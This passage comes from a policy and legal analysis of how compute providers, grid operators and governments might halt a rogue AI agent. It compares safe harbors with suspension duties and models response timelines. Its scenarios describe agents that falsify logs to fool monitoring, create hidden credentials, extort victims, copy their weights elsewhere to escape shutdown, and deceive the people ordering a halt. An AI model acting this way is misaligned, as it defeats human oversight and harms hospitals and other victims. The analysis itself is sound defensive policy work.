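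PJM has had less success in making curtailment a standing condition. In October federal regulators rejected most of its plan for connecting large users, including a proposal to curtail those that did not bring matching new generation. They found that the curtailment proposal intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. A permanent duty on data centers in the region may therefore have to come from state legislatures or Congress.

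### Response times and reliability

Federal officials can issue these orders quickly. PJM requested one on January 26, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, and the Secretary granted it the same day. But an order then has to pass through several companies before a generator starts. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. PJM issues an alert, normally the day before it expects a shortage.
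2. It calls on the customers it pays to reduce demand, and appeals to the public to use less.
3. It uses its other emergency resources, and then warns the companies that own the transmission lines that it may need backup generators.
4. It tells those companies to act, and they work with local utilities to contact each data center, usually through the customer's account representative.
5. If that isn't enough, it warns that utilities may have to cut customers off.

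The procedure sets no deadline for starting a generator. PJM asks for action as quickly as is safe and reliable. In a shortage of generation, PJM can move to the last step once utilities report trying to reach the data centers, even if no one answered. That makes sense for saving the grid, because PJM can cut other customers instead, but it would work poorly for stopping an AI agent at one particular site.

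Much of this system also relies on weather forecasts. PJM applied on June 27 for an order covering peaks it expected on July 1 and 2. The paid scheme in Texas requires at least 24 hours' notice, so it can be used before a heat wave but not against an attack that has already begun.

There is little evidence of how reliably data centers respond. PJM nearly used its order on the evening of July 2 but managed without it. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that backup generation was used in February, when three federal orders covered Florida during a cold spell, but in October the Congressional Research Service still said it was unclear how much it had actually been used. Comparable figures for paid and compulsory reductions do not seem to exist. The most useful data would be the share of sites that responded to each kind of request, how long they took, and how much of the promised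 reduction they delivered.

### Why cutting the power may not stop an AI

The main weakness of the analogy is that these rules work even if every computer keeps running. A grid operator only needs a data center to stop drawing power from the grid. When the supply fails, batteries power the machines for a few minutes while the generators start, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or more. In an application for one of the federal orders, PJM asked that utilities be expressly permitted to disconnect data centers so that the centers would switch to backup power automatically. Disconnection was intended to start the generators, not to shut down the computing.

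*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers cutting grid power to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. The paper calls this "at best a weak backstop" and places it last in a sequence of possible responses. One of the five problems it identifies is backup power, and it cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. Another is finding the building where the agent is running.

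American law would also cause delay. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid laws were never designed for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what was happening inside it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. By the time a court ruled, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

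The text of both electricity laws supports this conclusion. ERCOT can use its compulsory powers only in connection with a power shortage, so it could not use them on a data center whose tenant was attacking hospitals while electricity was plentiful. Section 202(c) is broader because an emergency can have "other causes". If an AI agent were disabling power plants, the Secretary might have a good case for acting. But an attack on hospitals alone would not normally threaten the grid, and the September ruling makes a wider reading harder to defend.

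Suppose Congress removed the legal obstacle and let an official order a utility to disconnect the building where the agent in the hospital example was running. If the site had full backup, its generators would keep the agent running and the attack would continue. If the generators could carry only 60 percent of the load, the operator would have to choose which machines to shut down. An operator that did not know about the agent might keep it running and switch off the clinics' appointment system.

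An order to stop the computing would therefore have to cover the batteries and generators as well as the grid connection. The utility cannot shut off the batteries and generators itself, because the data-center operator controls the equipment behind the meter. An operator willing to turn everything off could usually disconnect the agent's server instead, with much less damage. Cutting power makes more sense if the operator cannot isolate the right machine, or if the agent has taken over the controls the operator would normally use.

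The industry's acceptance of electricity cuts is also limited evidence that it would accept a duty to suspend workloads. A data center that switches to backup power pays for fuel and risks a generator failure, but its customers may notice nothing. A provider that halts a workload stops the service its customer is paying for.

Some of this preparation would also help in an AI emergency. Senate Bill 6 requires large new sites to disclose their backup generators to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. Officials would need the same information, for smaller sites as well, to know whether a power cut could work. The Texas rule that cut-off equipment must be ready before a site connects is also a good model, because a developer waiting for power has a strong reason to comply. For an AI shutdown, however, the equipment would also have to turn off the backup supply, and the duty would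 have to fall on the data-center operator, as it does in Sobel's British clause.

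## Incentives and enforcement compared

The .top registry ignored abuse reports until it risked losing its contract, and few companies contributed threat data even after Congress removed most of the legal risk. Both results are expected if companies compare the losses from acting with the losses from doing nothing. A simple model of that comparison shows what a safe harbor and a suspension duty each change.

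### The provider's choice

Suppose a compute provider suspects that a workload is dangerous but isn't sure. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the workload is dangerous.
- *L* is the provider's own loss from a missed halt, such as claims from victims and the departure of other customers.
- *C* is the cost of the claims it would face after a wrongful halt.
- *R* is the revenue it loses by halting, whether or not the workload was dangerous.

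If the provider leaves the workload running, its expected loss is *pL*. If it halts, it loses *R* for certain, and it also faces *C* if the workload was harmless. An unprotected provider that cares only about money therefore halts when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *R*.

A safe harbor removes the claims, so a protected provider halts when

*pL* > *R*.

In this invented example, *L* is $200 million, *C* is $50 million and *R* is $5 million. The unprotected provider halts only if the chance of danger is above 22 percent (55 divided by 250), while the protected provider halts above 2.5 percent (5 divided by 200). At a 10 percent chance, only the protected provider would halt.

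Whether that is an improvement depends on what everyone else stands to lose. Suppose society loses 10,000 from a missed halt, and 100 plus the provider's lost revenue from a wrongful one. Halting is then the right decision when the probability that a halt is warranted exceeds about 1 percent. The safe harbor brings the provider much closer to that threshold, though the provider still waits for a slightly higher probability than it should.

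The result depends heavily on *L*, however.

| Provider's own loss from a missed halt | Halts without protection above | Halts with a safe harbor above | Halting is right above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69% | 17% | 1% |
| 200 | 22% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 2.7% | 0.25% | 1% |

The first row could describe a small GPU rental firm, which cannot lose more than it owns. Even with full protection, it does not halt a workload until the chance of danger reaches 17 percent. The last row could describe a large cloud company that fears for its reputation. With a safe harbor, it halts workloads that have a 0.25 to 1 percent chance of danger, even though society would be better off leaving them running. A partial safe harbor that left about $16 million of claims in place would raise this company's threshold to roughly 1 percent.

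The example also assumes large claims. Standard cloud contracts cap damages at a year's fees, so *C* is often much smaller than 50. If *C* were 5, the provider in the middle row would halt above 4.9 percent without protection, and a safe harbor would only lower that threshold to 2.5 percent.

### Why the provider's own loss may be the wrong size

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) studies liability for private parties that can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Law firms, investment banks and accountants can face such liability for their clients' wrongdoing. A compute provider fits this description because its customer's agent cannot run without machines. In the model, gatekeeper liability raises *L*, whereas a safe harbor lowers *C*. A safe harbor alone therefore removes a deterrent to halting without giving the provider a new reason to halt.

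*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors in choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party would be sued, and administrative costs. Ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit explain why *L* can be so far below society's loss. A rental firm worth $30 million can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, and the victims may never learn whose machines the agent used. Both problems favor regulation, such as a suspension duty.

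Differences in knowledge do not clearly favor either a suspension duty or a safe harbor. The provider knows its customer and its machines, while officials may know that the same agent is attacking hospitals elsewhere. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators misjudge risks and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. This supports combining a duty with liability for failing to suspend more than it supports combining a duty with a safe harbor, which removes liability.

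Raising *L* too far could also leave some customers without service. A cloud company that faced ruinous liability for a missed halt might refuse small AI customers altogether, and those customers could not sue it for a halt that never happened. A California court expected a similar response from landlords in *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a case described by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A tenant injured in a gang shootout had sued the owner of a mobile home park for renting to gang members. The court refused to impose a duty to turn such tenants away, expecting that landlords would reject anyone who might be in a gang, or whose relatives might be. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) similarly argues that internet companies become less willing to host users' material when they may be liable for it.

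### What an order changes

An order backed by a daily fine makes it more expensive to leave the workload running. If the small firm with *L* at 30 has immunity for complying and puts the chance of danger at 5 percent, it expects to lose 1.5 by waiting and 5 by halting, so it would not halt without an order. A fine of more than 3.5 would change its decision. The July FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day would be enough within hours. Australia's fine of about A$198,000 would not be, although the threat of prison or of government staff entering the building might be. The order is also evidence. If officials know something that the provider doesn't, a reasonable provider should raise its estimate of *p*.

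Without compliance immunity, a provider may gain by delaying. Suppose a cloud host doubts that an order binds it and expects a court to settle the matter in *d* days. If it halts now, it risks wrongful-halt claims of (1 − *p*)*C*. If it waits and the court confirms the order, it can halt without that risk, but in the meantime it pays a daily fine *F* and bears the risk of a missed halt. Leaving aside lost revenue, waiting is cheaper when

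*Fd* + *pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

With *L* at 200, *C* at 50 and a 5 percent chance of danger, the claims would cost the host 47.5 on average and a missed halt would cost it 10. If the fine is $10 million a day, the host gains by waiting for any ruling it expects in less than four days. Doubling the fine shortens that period to less than two days. Compliance immunity removes the gain entirely by reducing *C* to zero, and the government does not have to collect anything.

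A suspension duty by itself adds no fine until an order arrives, so it doesn't change the cloud company's calculation at nine o'clock in the hospital example. If the duty comes with compliance immunity but no safe harbor, it can even delay the halt. Suppose the company puts the chance of danger at 40 percent, with the other numbers as before. If it expects no order, it halts at once, because it expects to lose 80 by leaving the agent running and 35 by halting. Now suppose it expects an order at noon, with immunity, and thinks a quarter of the harm would happen by then. By waiting, it expects to lose 20 from harm and 5 in revenue, for a total of 25, so it lets the agent run for three more hours to get immunity. Australia's statute creates this incentive, and a safe harbor for the earlier halt would remove it.

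A preparedness duty applies from the beginning and can change the company's calculation even without an order or immunity. If the company can isolate the agent without suspending the clinics' appointment system, a mistaken halt does less damage. Suppose *C* falls from 50 to 10 and *R* from 5 to 1. The unprotected company's threshold then drops from 22 percent to about 5 percent, which is most of the reduction a full safe harbor would achieve.

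### Evidence from people who rescue strangers

American law has long faced a similar choice about bystanders. In most states, nobody has to help a stranger in danger, even when helping would be easy. William Landes and Richard Posner published the classic economic defense of that rule in 1978. *Liability for omissions in tort law* (2011), a review of the literature that followed, suggests that a duty to help might backfire by crowding out altruism or by leading people to avoid situations in which they might have to help. Opponents of such laws have predicted that people would stay away from beaches. The equivalent for a GPU rental firm would be turning away AI customers or moving its machines abroad.

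Later work covered by the same review found that a duty may be efficient if the rescuer has a special relationship with the victim or with whoever is causing the harm. A compute provider has such a relationship with its customer, because it has a contract with them and supplies the machines. The economic argument against making strangers rescue each other therefore applies only weakly to a suspension duty.

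Law professor David Hyman collected reports of American rescues and failures to rescue from 1994 to 2004. He found an average of 1.7 failures a year, compared with 263 rescues that put the rescuer at risk and 1,003 that did not, according to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone. Three states, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Vermont, imposed a general duty to help, and Hyman found no evidence that it changed the number of rescues or failures there, according to Mondaq's *Duty to Rescue*.

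This is weak evidence for giving compute providers a safe harbor instead of a duty. It suggests that people already want to help, and such people need protection more than an order, but Hyman acknowledged that many failures to rescue probably go unreported (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Why It's Hard to Punish Bad Samaritans*, 2017). Vermont's maximum fine was $100, and nobody appears to have been prosecuted in any of the three states, so these laws can't show what a fine of $10 million a day would do. Hyman also thought rescuers acted largely on instinct, whereas a company's managers and lawyers will think about the revenue.

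Hyman's warning about anecdotes applies better to compute providers. In *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he described how each publicized failure to rescue leads politicians to propose a new duty, on the untested assumption that such failures are common. The AI bills that followed the Hugging Face intrusion rest on a similar assumption, since nobody has counted how often compute providers leave dangerous workloads running.

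A duty may also discourage people from helping later. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, pointed out that a witness who breaks such a duty by failing to report a crime promptly has a reason to stay silent when the police look for witnesses. A cloud company that ignored the hospitals' warning at nine o'clock might likewise be reluctant to hand over its logs at noon if the logs would prove a breach.

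Volokh expects this problem to be smaller where records make a violation easy to discover. Doctors, for example, must report gunshot wounds and know that hospital files and colleagues could expose them if they don't. Compute providers are more like doctors than passers-by, since the hospitals would have copies of their complaint and the provider would have billing records. A duty that begins with an official order largely avoids the problem, because nobody can plausibly deny receiving one. The problem is more likely under a duty to act on any good evidence, like the one for domain registrars. Volokh discusses one remedy, a "second chance" defense for people who come forward late or answer questions truthfully, and a statute could offer providers the same defense.

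### Reputation, long relationships and shares

Courts and legislatures shielded online platforms from liability partly because they believed companies would prevent harm to protect their reputations. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, describe this belief as speculation and note that bad actors have used platforms to cause devastating harm. The same belief underlies the obvious objection to the model, that companies will halt dangerous workloads without legal pressure because they care about their reputations.

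Reputation raises *L* only if the public finds out whose machines the agent used. It also raises the cost of halting, because other customers may wonder whether they will be next. An Indian company that read about Microsoft cutting off Nayara Energy had good reason to wonder this. Which effect is larger probably depends on how visible the harm is. For example, Microsoft acted on the Israeli recordings only after journalists reported them.

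Repeated dealings complicate the model in a similar way. A developer that rents chips for years is worth much more to its provider than the revenue lost during one halt. If the halt put $100 million of future business at risk, *R* would rise from 5 to 105, and even the protected provider in the main example would wait until danger was more likely than not. But a long-standing customer might forgive a short, mistaken halt, because it needs the provider too. Both effects make a safe harbor less useful, since the provider then worries more about losing the customer than about being sued by it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this dependence on clients among the well-recognized flaws of relying on gatekeepers.

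Shareholdings can strengthen that dependence. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Suppose a provider owns a quarter of a developer and a halt would reduce the developer's value by $400 million. The provider would lose another $100 million through its shares, so with *L* at 200 its threshold for halting would be 52.5 percent, even with a safe harbor. But if a disaster would cut the developer's value by $4 billion, the provider's shares would lose value too, raising *L* to 1,200 and lowering the threshold to about 9 percent.

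Part-ownership makes the provider more reluctant in this example, though it doesn't always, and the threshold is still far above 1 percent. Managers may also give more weight to a certain, immediate loss than to one that may never happen. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's competition authority were examining whether these ties harmed competition.

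When the developer and the provider are the same company, a safe harbor has no effect on how the company treats its own workloads, because a company does not sue itself. Only a duty to suspend, or liability to victims, can change its decision. Heim and colleagues would apply their proposed rules to computing that an AI company supplies to itself, so that the company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer.

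### What each design costs to enforce

To enforce a suspension duty, officials need a register that lists, for each provider, a contact who will answer at night. They also need drills to show that the contact can act on an order, inspectors to check the equipment, and proof afterward that the workload has stopped. A provider can fairly easily show that it turned off a server, but it is much harder to show that the customer has not restarted the same agent somewhere else.

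Most of these costs recur every year, even if there is never an emergency. If, again with invented numbers, 200 providers each spent $500,000 a year on preparation, the total would be $100 million a year. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the duty would pay for itself only by reducing the annual chance of that disaster by at least one percentage point. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would. Covering only the largest providers would be cheaper but would miss a small firm with a dangerous agent. Broad coverage could lead to delays like those to CISA's reporting rule.

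Governments can pass some enforcement work to companies. *The New Gatekeepers*, by Rory Van Loo, describes how American regulators make companies police the businesses they deal with. The companies must reserve a right in their contracts to inspect these businesses, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo thinks this could help regulators that lack resources, but warns that a bad design would give companies unaccountable power. A cloud company required to police AI developers, including some of its competitors, could easily have that kind of power.

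A safe harbor needs no register or inspectors. Its costs arise when a customer sues over a halt and a court has to decide whether the provider acted in good faith. The court would have to determine what the provider knew at the time, whether it made reasonable checks, and whether it had another motive, such as harming a rival. Litigation is slow and expensive for both sides, but it happens only when a customer has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

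The larger problem may be legal uncertainty. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make errors, the risk of litigation discourages companies from doing socially useful things. They propose setting safety standards in advance, so that compliance would rule out liability in some situations and reduce the penalty in others.

A statute could list the steps a provider must take for a halt to be protected. The provider might have to try to reach the customer, confirm who sent the complaint, choose the narrowest halt available, keep the logs, and reconnect the customer promptly if the suspicion proved wrong. A provider that took these steps would not have to argue about its state of mind. The list would also fix a weakness in the model's pure safe harbor, where a provider has little reason to check anything before a halt because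 it cannot be sued. But somebody would have to write the list and keep it up to date, which would bring back part of the cost of regulation.

### The privacy objection to compelled monitoring

A duty to detect dangerous workloads might require a provider to look at its customers' data, whereas a duty to halt a workload when ordered does not. In the United States, requiring providers to look raises constitutional problems, which *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) describes in detail. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data so that the cloud company can't read it, even during processing. A law that required these companies to inspect this data could force them to build a way around their own security.

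The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government and its agents. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies were not government agents when they chose to scan for images of child sexual abuse, even though the law required them to report what they found. In one case, Facebook's bare statement that it had its own business purpose was enough. Lu thinks that argument would be hard to make for a cloud company that began examining training data only because a new statute required it.

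Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the caller has given them to the telephone company. By analogy, Lu expects the amendment to protect encrypted content but not records of how much computing power a customer bought and used. Courts have not ruled on encrypted cloud data, and they disagree about whether customers consent to searches by accepting a company's terms of service.

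Appeals courts are split over whether officials may open a file without a warrant if a company's software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. A provider that forwarded automated warnings about AI workloads would therefore be safer if a person reviewed them first. But if it reviewed them mainly to help the government, a court might treat it as a government agent.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow the government to require them to disclose plain facts, such as the size and date of a training run. Lu is less sure that it could require a provider to judge whether a customer's model is capable of malicious use, because that judgment is partly opinion. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be unconstitutional compelled speech. This seems the least certain part of the argument. Some scholars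 think purely functional code is not protected speech, and the best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock an attacker's iPhone, ended before the courts resolved it.

These objections are strong against a law that makes providers search for danger, but weak against an ordinary suspension duty, under which the authority supplies the evidence and the provider can disconnect an encrypted machine without reading anything on it. They also hardly apply to a safe harbor, as long as the provider decides for its own reasons whether to investigate.

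Lu recommends limiting any monitoring to objective usage data, and concedes that giving regulators less information makes the scheme less useful to them. The loss would be small in the hospital example, because the hospitals' own logs show the attack. It would be much larger for a secret training run, which has not yet harmed anyone who could report it.

### Objections about cost and objections about safety

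Companies have objected to nearly every duty in the seven cases, for very different reasons. One rough way to sort the objections is by whether they would disappear if the government paid the company's expenses and protected it from lawsuits.

Domain registrars worried about the administrative burden of investigating abuse. The dispute over data centers in Texas was largely about connection fees and deadlines. OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive companies out of California. The Austrian registry complained that others demand suspensions without accepting liability, an objection that is also mostly about who pays. Lawmakers can answer these objections with money, immunity or a narrow rule like the one the registrars accepted.

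Objections about safety would remain even if compliance were free. Microsoft told the Australian government that outsiders directing a company's response could make an attack worse. Cloudflare feared that each site it dropped would encourage authoritarian governments to demand more. The registries have also dealt with criminal gangs that file fake complaints against each other, and a cloud company that acted on a fake complaint could shut down a hospital's system. Careful drafting helps more than money with these problems. A statute could include the limits on orders that Perez proposes and also let the provider's engineers decide how to carry out a halt.

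A few objections are about whether a rule would work, rather than about cost or safety. Lu cites 2021 comment letters by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Information Technology Industry Council on an American plan for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Customers could defeat such checks with stolen credentials, shell companies or accounts bought from someone who had already passed. This is a serious problem for a register of dangerous customers, but it matters much less for a halt, because a provider can disconnect a machine without knowing who is behind the account.

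Cloud companies have an incentive to present a cost to themselves as a danger to the public, because the public cares more about outages than about the companies' profits. As with the Australian powers, their safety arguments are more convincing against letting officials operate a company's systems than against ordering the company to stop one customer's workload.

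## Which design works faster in an emergency

Halting an agent after it has done its damage achieves little, whatever incentives led the provider to act. Speed depends mostly on who must learn of the danger and who must decide whether to halt the agent. Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University team that considered cutting grid power to stop an AI, arranged the possible responses in six escalating steps, ending with the least precise and most disruptive.

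| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the firm that deploys the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily or revoke credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
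| 4. Shut down the facility | The data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel disconnection from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation landlords | Officials must reach many firms, one missed route is enough, and their legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

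A safe harbor makes steps 2 and 4 less risky for a willing provider. A suspension duty removes the need for a court order at step 4 and could supply the missing powers at step 5. Neither design helps anyone detect the agent. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI could cause several of these failures on purpose, for instance by deceiving or coercing the people who would order the shutdown.

### An agent on leased servers

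The Brown team's example involves a moderately capable agent, far short of superintelligence. A frontier developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the running agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. It takes payments from its victims, disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

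Suppose the compute provider can disconnect the firm's machines, and the law gives it either a safe harbor or a suspension duty. Nobody has timed either design against such an agent, but two incidents from the summer of 2026 give some of the numbers.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents entered the company's production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Detection and response therefore took about two days, but the agents gained administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A hospital would probably take longer than Hugging Face to notice an intrusion.

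The other incident shows how quickly officials can act. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the concern to senior officials on a Thursday, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

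The best available figure for how long a company's own decision takes comes from a rule OpenAI adopted after the July intrusion. When its monitoring flags an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

| Step | Safe harbor | Suspension duty | Basis |
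|---|---|---|---|
| A victim detects the break-in | 2 days | 2 days | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| A warning reaches whoever decides | 3 hours | 24 hours | Assumption |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 24 hours | OpenAI's internal rule; Amazon's warning in June |
| Written order | None | 4.5 hours | The June order |
| Delivery to the right provider | None | 2 hours | Assumption |
| Locating the machines | 1 hour | 1 hour | Assumption |
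| Halting | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Assumption (Anthropic took about 4.5 hours) |
| **From detection to halt** | **5 hours** | **56 hours** | |
| Checking that the halt worked | A day or more | A day or more | Assumption |

Five hours is a best case, because OpenAI's rule applies to its own agents and its responders don't risk losing a customer. If the leasing company takes more than about 51 hours to decide, the suspension duty is faster, and a provider that has only a safe harbor may never act. The 56 hours could also be too low, because in June officials were dealing with a famous company whose phone number they had, and Amazon had brought them the evidence.

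### Where a safe harbor loses time

The leasing company in the Brown example has good reason to hesitate, because its customer sells cyber operations and a hospital's complaint may look like a misunderstanding about an authorized test. The company would naturally ask the customer, which will check logs that the agent has falsified and honestly reply that nothing is wrong. Asking the customer is the usual precaution against a wrongful halt, but here it makes a missed halt more likely. Phoning the hospital to ask whether it hired a tester would be better, because its security chief can answer from memory without relying on the falsified logs.

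Permission to stop something also doesn't make people quick to stop it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. These two accidents suggest that a provider's staff would need practice as well as legal protection, though they can't prove that the campaign worked.

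Duties can fail in the same way. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but according to a figure Perez cites, they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

### Where a duty loses time

Officials first have to learn about the agent. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That would help little in the Brown example, because the developer cannot see what the agent is doing. Perez also points out that the statute doesn't specify what the authority should do with the report.

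Officials have to agree that a situation is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, found no common framework for recognizing a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommended shared detection criteria, better tracking of computing resources, and regular exercises in escalating an alarm. The American bills of July 2026 proposed triggers, but none of the bills is law.

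Finding the right company may take longer than any other step. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected too. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. This was a week after Hugging Face had cut off access, so an official who wanted to serve an order on July 14 would not have known where to send it.

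Officials do have one advantage over a provider. If an agent attacks through hijacked machines, victims will complain to the machines' owners, and each owner will see only a fragment of the attack. An agency that collects the complaints could see the pattern. RAND researchers suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting, which would help an agency do this, but only if someone there compares the reports as they come in.

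How quickly an order can be issued depends on who may issue it. Perez contrasts two American laws. Under the workplace safety statute, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit would be impracticable. An AI statute modeled on the Clean Air Act would avoid the court delay that Colgan and colleagues fear at step 4.

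### After the machines stop

Disconnecting the agent doesn't end the incident under either design. In the Brown example, nobody has a complete list of the credentials the agent created, so a second copy could log back in to the victims' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the July agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's technical report describes other companies whose exposed credentials the agents used.

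Somebody therefore has to check for new logins at a few hundred organizations. The firm's logs can't be trusted for this because the agent falsified them, so the provider's network records are especially important. Both a safe harbor and an order should require the provider to keep those records, and to disconnect the network before it considers cutting power. Perez observes that the EU's AI Act sets out which companies must notify each other about a dangerous system but requires none of them to confirm that the system has stopped running. An order could fix that by naming the person who must report back and setting a deadline.

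### Five providers, one of them abroad

Suppose the agent runs at five providers, one of them in another country. Under a safe harbor, each provider decides for itself whether to suspend the agent. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so within a day, the chance that all five will is about 33 percent.

A suspension duty works better for the four domestic providers. Officials decide once and can send all four orders at once, although under a statute like Australia's they must name each company. The foreign provider can ignore an order. Officials could ask its government for help or have domestic carriers block its traffic. Blocking is step 5 in the Brown sequence, and it fails if any route stays open.

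Providers also need to halt the agent at the same time. If one provider disconnects it at noon and another at six, the agent has six hours' warning and somewhere to continue working. It may be worth leaving the agent running for another hour so that all the providers can act together. A safe harbor would need to protect both that delay and conversations between competitors about a shared customer.

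Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that would bind every party whose cooperation is needed to stop a system. This would suit a known service that depends on several companies. It would be less useful against an agent that rents extra machines under a false name, because the providers of those machines would not be in the plan. Willison reports that the July intrusion involved at least one outside provider, Modal, which rents out computing.

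Voluntary cooperation can cross borders. When the Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, ICANN brought together antivirus companies, domain registries, registrars and service providers to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left. An American safe harbor would make it easier for American companies to join a similar group to contain AI agents, but it would not protect foreign members from lawsuits in their own countries.

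### An agent that moves faster than orders

Colgan and colleagues concede that their analysis doesn't apply to every agent. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order, shutting down the original site probably won't stop it. Copying one terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so an agent with machines ready at the other end could escape even the five-hour halt.

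Some writers are more pessimistic. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* describes the view that if AI capabilities rise very suddenly, the first system to threaten humanity would probably be the last, because nobody could seriously oppose it. *Can't we just unplug it?* says that faster ways to shut down servers or data centers may be only "a minor palliative" for such rapid gains. If they are right, the choice between a duty and a safe harbor hardly matters.

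The reply is that a dangerous AI may not be that capable. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* itself raises the possibility of systems that are strong in some ways and exploitable in others, and notes that current models need a lot of computing power and data. A copied frontier model still needs expensive chips, so it can run in far fewer places than an ordinary computer virus can. But running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect possible hiding places to be more numerous, smaller and less visible than training sites. The reply also gets weaker as small models improve.

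Speed matters most when an agent can move to new machines, but not instantly. An agent that needs a day to move would escape a 56-hour order but not a five-hour halt. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, which is another reason to act quickly. Officials could narrow the gap by reusing their first decision. If they only had to write and deliver a new order each time the agent moved, each later halt would take about eight hours under the table's assumptions.

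A more drastic approach is to make AI chips that work only with a valid authorization, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. An agent that fled abroad would need authorized chips there too. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate.

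Perez also plans for cases where no halt is fast enough. The law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding bank transfers before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. It could also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service while AI systems are down. Both measures would limit the harm from a missed halt, and the service requirement would also limit the harm from a wrongful one.

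### A provider that owns part of the developer

Under the earlier decision model, a leasing company could be more reluctant to halt if it also held shares in the developer that licensed the model. In the June incident, however, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors (Herrera and Nolan 2026), found the problem while stress-testing Fable 5. An investor that also sells a developer's models has a reason to test them carefully, so it may notice a danger before anyone else.

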